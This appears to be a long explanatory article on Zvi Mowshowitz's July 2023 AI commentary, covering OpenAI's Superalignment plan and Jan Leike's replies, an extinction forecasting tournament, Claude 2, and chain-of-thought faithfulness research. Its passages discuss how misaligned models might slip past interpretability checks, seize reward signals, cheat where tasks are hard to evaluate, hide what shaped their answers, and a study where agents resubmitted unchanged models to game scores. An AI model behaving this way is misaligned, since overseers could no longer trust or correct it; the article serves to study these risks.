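# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of July 2023: Superalignment, Claude 2, Llama 2 and the White House commitments

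## Mowshowitz's weekly AI posts in the summer of 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who has published a long weekly digest of AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, since February 2023. He previously played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked as a trader, and in 2020 he began writing weekly posts about Covid-19. He used the same format for AI after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and the chatbot threatened some users and told one that it loved him. He publishes each post on Substack, WordPress and LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk.

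July 2023 gave him a lot to write about. OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, Anthropic released its model Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. His main AI posts that month were:

- 6 July: *AI #19: Hofstadter, Sutskever, Leike*
- 11 July: *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a separate post on the OpenAI team
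- 13 July: *AI #20**: Code Interpreter and Claude 2.0 for Everyone*
- 20 July: *AI #21**: The Cup Overfloweth*
- 25 July: *Anthropic Observations*, a separate post on the company behind Claude
- 27 July: *AI #22**: Into the Weeds*

### How a weekly post works

The contents list of *AI #21* has 22 headings, most of which recur every week. The first two after the front matter are "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". By "mundane utility", Mowshowitz means the ordinary practical usefulness of present AI systems. The next sections cover image generators, deepfakes, jobs, new products and, about two thirds of the way down, "The Quest for Sane Regulation". The last sections discuss whether anyone can control a machine much smarter than people and who is or isn't worried that it will kill everyone, and the post ends with jokes.

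Under each heading he quotes something at length, often a paper's summary or a run of tweets, and then argues with it. One item in that post concerned two Anthropic papers on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers tested whether the answer actually depends on the written steps by cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake to it and checking whether the answer changed. They also compared answers with and without written reasoning across models of different sizes. On most tasks the larger models depended less on the written reasoning, which the researchers took to mean that this reasoning was less faithful. Mowshowitz objected that a larger model is also better at answering without writing anything down, so its answer should change less often anyway. "These seem like the wrong metrics?" he wrote, though he called the work overall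 "great stuff".

He writes fast and usually says what he has not checked. He said, for example, that he couldn't tell whether China's new rules for generative AI would take effect or be enforced. He postpones stories that are too big for the week. In the post of 20 July, after a trip to Seattle, he held over four: Llama 2, Elon Musk's new company xAI, a Vox profile of Anthropic, and the claim that OpenAI's model GPT-4 was getting worse. He covered three of them in *AI #22* a week later and gave Anthropic its own post.

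### The field in early July 2023

GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was the leading frontier model, one at or beyond the most capable level then available. *AI forecasting two years in* reported that the best published scores as of 30 June 2023 were 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, by GPT-4, and 69.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by another system. Google's Bard had gained image input and more languages, but Mowshowitz thought it still did poorly "at the core task". Models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, were less capable. They often did well on the benchmarks their developers favoured, but Mowshowitz wrote on 6 July that on tests nobody had prepared for, they had yet to match even GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

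Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its designers intend. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. It depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones, which they may not be able to do when the work is too hard for them to follow. Scalable oversight is an attempt to solve this problem by using AI systems to help people judge such work. A more ambitious proposal is the automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as able as a human researcher that would do alignment research.

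Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the Center for AI Safety explained it in *AISN #14* that month, means a system that performs well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, as people do. Superintelligence means a system much more capable than any human, and OpenAI used the word for a level well above AGI. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that such a system could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. The company used "Superalignment" for both the problem of aligning superintelligence and the team it set up to solve it.

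### Keen on the tools, afraid of their successors

Mowshowitz used these systems daily and liked them. He reported in *AI #21* that he often got better answers by working with a model than either he or the model could produce alone, provided he knew when to check for errors. He was also impatient with people who wanted to hold the tools back over small harms. When the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records, asking among other things how the company dealt with false statements about real people, he thought the agency had its priorities backwards. He argued that the inquiry would teach OpenAI to design safety procedures that look good on paper, and would make useful products worse without stopping anyone from building a dangerous frontier model.

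In *AI #20*, Mowshowitz responded to Bill Gates's essay on AI risk. Gates discussed deepfakes, election interference, lost jobs and students who never learn to write, and concluded that people would manage. Mowshowitz agreed on every count, but only for systems below a certain threshold of capability, which he noted were the only ones Gates discussed. He also pointed out that Gates had signed a public statement warning of extinction from AI.

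In the same post, Mowshowitz explained why his optimism stopped at the threshold. He was replying to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who expected society to cope because it is robust and because people spend more on safety as they grow richer. Mowshowitz thought this "largely spot on" for present systems. But he argued that society is robust because humans are the most capable agents around and can repair what goes wrong, which would no longer be true with AGI. He thought the spending argument failed too, because almost all of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it, and the company would have to pay for caution before there was any damage to point to.

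This is also why he kept asking the laboratories for a security mindset, the habit of assuming that a safeguard will fail in ways its designers did not foresee. He expected defenders to win without it against web pages written to trick chatbots into recommending products, because they would see each new trick and could respond. They would not get a second chance against a system able to wipe out humanity. He also mentioned in *AI #22* that he helped allocate grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI safety.

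The post of 6 July reported that Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had changed his mind about AGI. He had long thought it hundreds of years away, but now expected AI to eclipse humans soon, perhaps within five or twenty years, and found the prospect terrifying. Mowshowitz saw this as part of a pattern in which people put off thinking about the consequences of AGI until some evidence makes it seem close, and then often speak very frankly about the danger.

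### The extinction tournament

A large group of forecasters had spent months on the same question and hardly changed their estimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-term questions) and 89 experts, most of them specialists in some kind of catastrophic risk. They forecast alone, debated within their own group, and then debated the other group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert ended up putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

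Mowshowitz dismissed the tournament's results when they came out in July 2023. He wrote in *AI #20* that the forecasters had spent very little time on extinction and had little reason to get it right, since nobody can ever be penalised for putting the risk too low. He returned to the subject a week later, in *AI #21*, because Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had gone through the numbers. Mowshowitz said the tournament should change one's own probabilities "essentially not at all".

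Alexander had found a forecast that already looked wrong. The superforecasters' median estimate for the costliest AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a comparison Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives the experts' median as $60 million, so the leaked cost was slightly above their figure too, with almost 18 months of the forecast period left. Some forecasters reasoned that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, and that Meta and Google were cutting spending. Others pointed to competition between well-funded companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement quoted in the same weekly post that the company had spent more than six months on safety work between GPT-4's initial training and its release. By that account, training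 ended no later than September 2022, when the forecasters could still revise their answers, which makes the miss worse.

Mowshowitz's own argument was that the superforecasters' predictions were inconsistent. By his reading, they gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, yet their forecast of global temperature for that year looked the same as one for a world without AGI, with no better power plants or cheap carbon removal. He called this "a sterile AGI" and compared it to the cartoon *Futurama*, where machines are as smart as people and life carries on much as before. He argued that someone who expects that hasn't understood what AGI is, so their estimate of the danger can be ignored.

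That is a lot to rest on one temperature question. The forecasters had also answered a question about the size of the economy, though Mowshowitz said he could find none. They estimated the chance that world output would, in some year before 2100, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Hadshar gives medians of 2.75% for the superforecasters and 19% for the experts. These figures support Mowshowitz's description of the superforecasters much better than the temperature forecast does. It is less clear that they show confusion, because a person can believe that AGI will come and that factories, laws and habits will slow its effects for decades. Goldman Sachs took a similarly modest view of AI that July, predicting a 7% rise in annual global output, and Mowshowitz accused the bank too of "a profound lack of imagination".

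His complaint about effort is weaker, and he reported some of the evidence against it. One participant wrote that the engagement was good and serious but had failed to change anyone's mind. Another, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, remembered little real argument and a lot of suspicion that AI was all hype. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) found that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. That is more than "very little time", but there were 59 questions, and forty hours divided evenly among them is about forty minutes each, including debate.

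A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI #21* described the sceptics more sympathetically. In the commenter's view, the sceptics could follow the arguments but found the conclusion so outlandish that a hidden mistake seemed more likely. They reminded the commenter of Da Shi, a character in the novel *The Three-Body Problem* who refuses to be awed by an apparent miracle in the sky and correctly believes it is a trick. The commenter thought the sceptics accepted the forecasts of AI systems' benchmark scores and doubted only that the scores meant much.

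The benchmark forecasts can now be compared with what happened, and the superforecasters were the more sceptical group there too. The Forecasting Research Institute published its check on 2 September 2025, covering 38 questions that had come due. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

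| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Better forecasts were possible at the time. *AI forecasting two years in* describes predictions for MATH and MMLU that its author published in July 2022, a year before the results. Both results fell near the middle of the predicted range.

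Mowshowitz was right that the tournament's participants, especially the superforecasters, had underrated AI. The check provides weaker support for his decision to ignore their views on extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because both had expected more progress in climate technology than occurred. The institute also found almost no correlation between how well people did on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so their track records don't help in choosing between the 1% and 6% estimates.

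The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. By 2026 the institute was also comparing AI models with the superforecasters, and *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

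## 5 to 20 July: OpenAI's Superalignment team, Mowshowitz's critique and Leike's reply

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI said that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI, and gave itself four years to find one. It said that solving the problem included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the solution worked. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the new Superalignment team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Leike put the four-year deadline at mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview released on 27 July.

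The company also pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the pledge covered only a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 by 2027, the pledge would still be 20 units in total, or 2% of what it had in 2027. Mowshowitz pointed out this limit at once, but still thought the amount was far more than anyone had expected. Leike believed it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then.

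### The plan

OpenAI did not expect RLHF to work on systems much smarter than the people rating them. It therefore proposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

To make the researcher itself trustworthy first, the team would train it with scalable oversight and study how that training carried over to tasks nobody could check. The team would then validate the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and automated interpretability, which looks for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that a model might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

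Mowshowitz gave the description of the problem an A+ and called the pledge a "real and meaningful commitment". He was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, which he thought worked on the easier problems in the hope that solving them would make the hard ones solvable. Leike replied in a long comment under the post. Mowshowitz reprinted the comment in *AI #21* with his own replies, and called it by far the best his blog had ever received.

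### Building the researcher, or being ready for it

Mowshowitz argued that alignment research takes general skill and knowledge, so a human-level AI alignment researcher would be an AGI and would be equally good at research into making AI more capable. OpenAI would have to align that AGI before it could get help from it. He also thought the target was narrow, because a system below human level would not be useful enough, and the team might fail to align one well above it, perhaps without noticing. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, likewise warned that the first human-level system could run amok before anyone got it to work on alignment.

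Leike replied that the team was not trying to teach AI to do research. He expected automated AI research to arrive whatever the team did, and the team's job was to have alignment techniques ready for the first system capable of it. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which gave the goal as "to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Mowshowitz wrote that essentially everyone he knew had taken the announcement to mean some version of teaching AI to do research. He called Leike's clarification "a huge positive update".

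Mowshowitz still doubted that the team's target, a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, could exist. Leike thought models were moving fairly slowly through the human range, with GPT-4 perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research, provided they were aligned well enough. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4 was well below human level overall and matched people on many tasks largely because its training taught it to imitate them there. He expected a system that could do all of a researcher's thinking to be superhuman overall, because it would also keep the abilities in which AI already beats people. If so, the team would have to align something smarter than people at the first step.

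### The game of telephone

Mowshowitz expected that if system A aligned B, B aligned C, and C aligned D, flaws would carry over and grow at each step, as in the game of telephone. Each system would be aligning one more capable than itself, and alignment is not a mathematical property that it could check and pass on intact.

Leike compared the plan to building the first compiler, a program that translates code written by people into machine instructions. Writing a modern compiler directly in machine instructions would be insane, so programmers write a minimal one that way and use it to compile a better version written in a more convenient language. He also denied that the plan needed a chain of command. If people train a model with RLHF and the model suggests a change that reduces false statements, they can retrain it with the improved method, and people are still doing the aligning.

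Mowshowitz called this a "great point", because an idea that people can use themselves does not pass the model's flaws on to later models. But if people do all the aligning, nothing limits how far the final system surpasses them, and he asked how they would understand what was going on. He also noted that a compiler with a hidden back door can pass it on to every compiler it builds. The compiler analogy also makes the plan look a little stronger than it is, since human intentions have no written definition to check a system against, as a programming language does for its compilers.

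### A chess position and a checkmate

Much of Leike's optimism rested on a claim from an earlier essay that evaluating work is easier than producing it, so people could check research they could not do themselves. Mowshowitz found most of the essay's examples unconvincing. He questioned whether judging Twitter's effects on society was easier than building Twitter. Leike had cited 77% agreement between reviewers on whether to accept academic papers, a rate Mowshowitz thought was terrible. When two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree about 23% of papers, at least 11.5% of their verdicts are wrong. Mowshowitz also said that judging a chess position takes almost the same skill as playing well.

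Leike agreed about the chess position, but said that anyone who knows the rules can see who has won. Mowshowitz accepted that checkmate and valid proofs are easy to recognise, but thought most of what an AI does in the world has no such clear end. Leike's comment did not address the stronger argument in Mowshowitz's original post, that even if 99% of tasks are easy to evaluate, a deceptive system will cheat in the other 1%.

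Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose comments Mowshowitz quoted at length, described a trade-off in what overseers should evaluate. If they approve each action in advance, the AI can't make full use of things it knows and they don't. If they judge only by results, they get more out of the AI, but its surest way to a high score may be to seize control of the sensors or the reward signal. Christiano thought it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research from AI before a takeover became a significant risk, but Mowshowitz found it very hard to see how.

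### What GPT-5 could show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and one of the field's best-known pessimists, asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing. Leike said one indicator would be how well aligning GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz called it "fatal" to measure progress on superintelligence this way. He argued that a method might work on GPT-5 only because the model was too weak to get round it, or might fail because GPT-5 was not capable enough to carry it out, even though it would work on a stronger system.

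Leike replied that the team's techniques had to start working on systems less advanced than the real automated researcher, and that GPT-5 was a good place to look. Mowshowitz then narrowed the disagreement to how much of the difficulty of aligning a human-level researcher would already appear in GPT-5. He thought very little would, as long as GPT-5 was no more dangerous than GPT-4, and he expected improved versions of RLHF to work well on GPT-5 but fail on the human-level researcher. His position is hard to test because, by his account, researchers would learn little from any model safe enough to experiment on.

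### How much a test leaks

Interpretability tools raise a similar difficulty. If developers find a suspicious pattern inside a model and retrain until it disappears, they may have removed the fault or only hidden it from the tool. Leike said which one happens depends on how much the developers let the test influence training. His example was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had selected models by their scores on its test set for years, and the test was still useful. If developers submitted only one model a week to the interpretability team, he wrote, they would leak at most 1 bit of information a week.

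A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. One verdict a week gives at most 52 bits a year, in principle enough to single out one of 2^52, or about 4.5 quadrillion, possibilities. The real figure would usually be lower. If the team passes 19 models out of 20, each verdict gives about 0.29 bits, or about 15 bits a year.

Mowshowitz thought this was exactly the right way to look at the problem, but noted that the limit applies only if the answer is a plain yes or no. A score with 1,024 (2^10) levels could leak 10 bits each time, and a year of weekly scores could leak 520 bits. He expected developers to be strongly tempted to ask for the extra detail.

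Counting bits also ignores the chance that a misaligned model passes by luck. Suppose the tool misses one misaligned model in ten, and the developers keep submitting new versions, all of them misaligned, until one passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that one passes within the first ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though the developers have received at most ten bits.

Leike and Mowshowitz mostly agreed on the last part of the plan, the deliberately misaligned models. Leike suggested that AI should be good at finding faults the team had planted, and Mowshowitz guessed that it would be, because people could tell it what to look for. Mowshowitz was more worried about faults nobody had thought to plant.

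### A bet against success

Mowshowitz bet M25 in play money on Manifold, a prediction market, that the team would not judge its own project a success. He described this as largely a bet on the team's honesty. He feared that OpenAI would wrongly believe it had solved the problem and go ahead with superintelligence. He wrote that he would happily accept a 0.1% chance of success if, in every other case, everyone knew that the project had failed and had learned from it. In another market, he bet that the team would make a significant partial breakthrough.

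Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected the company's culture to push the team towards work with immediate commercial value. The writer David Chapman called the announcement a PR move and suggested that 20% of compute might be a cheap way to placate uneasy employees. After the exchange with Leike, Mowshowitz thought the team was "very much a real thing". He added that even if Chapman was right, it might be good news, because it would mean that OpenAI's staff cared enough about safety that the company had to devote compute to it.

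### A weak model teaches a strong one

In his July post, Mowshowitz had said he would start with a plan like this by getting a "stupider" system to align a smarter one. The team published an experiment along these lines in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors and large ones for superintelligence.

They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

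(student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reward confident predictions. The results were much worse for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people will prefer. Reward modelling is the task closest to alignment because RLHF depends on it, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

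The experiment is only part of what Mowshowitz asked for. It tested whether a weak teacher can bring out knowledge that a strong model already has, and the researchers could measure the result because they had the correct answers, which nobody will have for work beyond human ability. The researchers also noted that a future model will have learned enough about human errors to imitate them, whereas GPT-4 may have learned little about the small model's errors. That may have made the problem easier in the experiment than it will be in practice.

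### The end of the team and the missing compute

By the time the paper came out, the team had effectively lost one of its leaders. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was soon back in charge, but Sutskever never returned to work and formally left in May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, and gave his reasons two days later. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, until they "finally reached a breaking point", that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Goldman (2024) reported the same day that OpenAI was folding the team into its wider research, less than eleven months after announcing it.

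For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. All said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share in the quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Most of the sources said the problem worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team no longer had Sutskever to argue for it, though one said the problem had existed from the start.

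Nobody had settled how to count the 20%, either. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike but didn't discuss the figure. They wrote of rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more work on models then in development and less on theories about future ones. Mowshowitz had objected to a similar approach when Leike proposed to learn from GPT-5.

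That summer a group of senators asked OpenAI, in a U.S. Senate letter (2024), whether it would honour the pledge. NDTV (2024) reported that OpenAI said the commitment still stood. OpenAI now described it as covering safety work across the whole company. The original pledge mentioned "many teams", which gives this some support, but OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, not for safety in general. OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the pledge to the letter, and by then 20% of the compute it had in 2023 will be a small share of its total.

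Mowshowitz's view had hardened by April 2026, when he discussed the episode in *OpenAI #16* under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake" and quoted Leike telling the New Yorker that it had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Chapman had guessed this in 2023. "Always fake" fits the compute pledge better than the team, which published serious research on the problem it was set up to study.

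### Automated alignment research in late 2026

With seven months of the four years left, AI agents can do some alignment research by themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Kirchner had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, and Fortune (2024) listed him among the researchers who left OpenAI that year.

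Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests that the agents had never seen. This is close to what Leike described in 2023, with the AI supplying a technique that people can read and apply themselves. The agents also got far more than one bit of feedback per attempt, and the leakage showed when they worked towards a single benchmark and the improvement did not generalise.

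After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

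One of their experiments follows Mowshowitz's suggestion almost literally. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet had raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version with Anthropic's full training. But the early Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet, and the audit covered only the ten faults the researchers had chosen.

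Mowshowitz's doubts about evaluation apply to everything outside such a list, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have developed a fuller version of them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a chain in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe, and argue that it could end in a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI in the chain is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Later research can't be relied on to correct them, because developers may already have deployed a dangerous system.

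Bowkis and colleagues are also concerned about how people add up the evidence. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they share a single blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10%. The researchers expect AI-generated research to have more shared blind spots than human research, because the agents doing it have the same weights and training data.

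People also still matter in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published on 30 October 2026, describes agents that create new benchmarks and reports that humans remained pivotal in coming up with the ideas. Chen and colleagues had found that giving their agents a human's idea to start from made no difference, but in that study people had already picked the faults and the tests.

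## 11 to 20 July: Claude 2 and the open release of Llama 2

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, the day Mowshowitz published his critique of Superalignment. People in the US and UK could use it free at a new website, claude.ai, and businesses paid the same price as for the previous version, Claude 1.3. It accepted prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, enough for a whole book. Willison (2023), a software developer, uploaded a 34,000-token file the next day and got "a workable summary".

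In its launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), Anthropic reported that the model scored 71.2% on HumanEval, a Python coding test, up from 56.0% for Claude 1.3. It also scored 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 76.5% on the multiple-choice section of the bar exam, gains of about three points each.

Mowshowitz had not yet tried Claude 2 when he assessed it on 13 July. He called it a modest improvement, worth perhaps between "0.1 and 0.2 GPTs", and thought it was still behind GPT-4 at coding. The models' HumanEval scores don't support his view on coding (OpenAI had published 67.0% for GPT-4), but HumanEval is a single test of short programs.

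He also went through the model card, Anthropic's technical summary. In it, Claude 2 scored 46 Elo points higher than Claude 1.3 for helpfulness and 35 higher for honesty, but 4 lower for harmlessness. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated d points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). By that formula, raters would prefer Claude 2's answer about 57% of the time for helpfulness, 55% for honesty and 49% for harmlessness.

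Yet Anthropic announced that Claude 2 was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses. That figure came from a different measure, an automated test on harmful prompts, and Mowshowitz distrusted it. Human checkers had found three false alarms among the answers the test flagged. He asked whether anyone had read the answers to the other 324 prompts, where the test might have missed harmful ones. Anthropic said only that its staff regularly checked results by hand.

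Within two days users had found a simple jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Mowshowitz didn't blame Anthropic, since no language model had yet resisted jailbreaks. Outside testers had found no signs that Claude 2 could copy itself and survive on its own. He thought the model was safe to release because it was too weak to do great damage even when jailbroken. A dangerous model would have to resist every jailbreak, and he saw no way to achieve that by fixing them one at a time. He also wanted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to speak more openly about extinction and to call for serious restrictions on frontier models.

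A week later, in *AI #21*, he passed on early reports that Claude 2 was much better than GPT-4 at sounding human and being funny, and that its caution generally did not severely limit its usefulness. But in his own test, when he asked whether Alabama or Japan had the higher GDP per person, Claude 2's answer began with the wrong word, followed by an attempt to explain the error away.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

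An explanation that comes after the answer can't have produced it. Chain of thought puts the reasoning first, but a model might still settle on an answer at the start and then write steps that lead to it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The test used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 samples of reasoning for each question.

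In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model clearly used its written steps. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

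How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the model gave a different answer with the reasoning than without it more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra processing time alone would help, and it didn't. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit probably didn't come from a code hidden in the phrasing.

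They then compared how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter model. This result prompted Mowshowitz's objection that a larger model may simply need the reasoning less.

The measure leaves a model that already knows the answers little room to score as faithful. If a model gets a share *a* of questions right without reasoning and a share *b* right with it, both answers must be right, and therefore identical, on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them. In the study, the large model scored 96% both ways on the easiest science questions, so its answers had to match at least 92% of the time, however carefully it used its reasoning. On the algebra problems it scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so the formula sets no minimum.

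Lanham and colleagues had proposed the same explanation. They suspected that larger models could often predict the answer confidently without the reasoning, and they noted that reasoning written after a model had settled on its answer could still be faithful. The finding still matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, because steps the model doesn't need may reveal little about how it reached its answer.

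Mowshowitz also had a doubt about the inserted mistakes. Written reasoning can help a model notice and correct an error, so it may be a good sign when a mistake doesn't change the answer.

### Later tests of the same question

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models, including Llama 2. They found another flaw in the measure. Weak models often favour one letter, such as A, so they give the same answer twice regardless of the reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, counted how often each model still picked the same letter, and divided its original score by that rate.

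After the correction, small models looked much more faithful, and differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the measure. Bentham and colleagues doubted that it was a valid measure of faithfulness. Their results give strong reason to question the metrics, as Mowshowitz did, although the larger Llama 2 models still scored as less faithful after the correction.

A better test needs a task that has known correct steps and that a model can't solve without writing them out. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave the model four letters in four boxes and a list of swaps, and had it write down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from the wrong arrangement or returned to the right answer.

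In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the smallest models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter models followed it 97% to 100% of the time. Small models often make mistakes tracking the letters anyway, which explains part of the gap. When Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been right up to that point, the smallest chat model still followed the change just 44% of the time.

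So on this task the larger models relied more on their reasoning. Without writing the steps, none of the capable models did better than chance (one in 24) on four or more swaps. With two swaps, accuracy without reasoning rose from 9% in the smallest Qwen3 chat model to 58% in the largest. Xin expects models to rely less on written steps as they become able to do more of the work internally. This agrees with the 2023 result and Mowshowitz's explanation of it, but the evidence comes from a single artificial task and from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

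Another approach is to check whether the reasoning mentions something that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user, to 498 questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Mowshowitz's objection is weaker here, because a model that keeps the answer it already knew isn't counted.

Across 12 open-weight models, the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did, though the largest model had the highest rate. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who sees only the answer would miss most of them. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures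 depend on the method used.

### Splitting a question into parts

In the second Anthropic paper in *AI #21*, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tried to make models depend more on their reasoning by having them break each question into simpler ones. To decide whether two bands have the same number of members, for instance, a model can first work out how many are in each.

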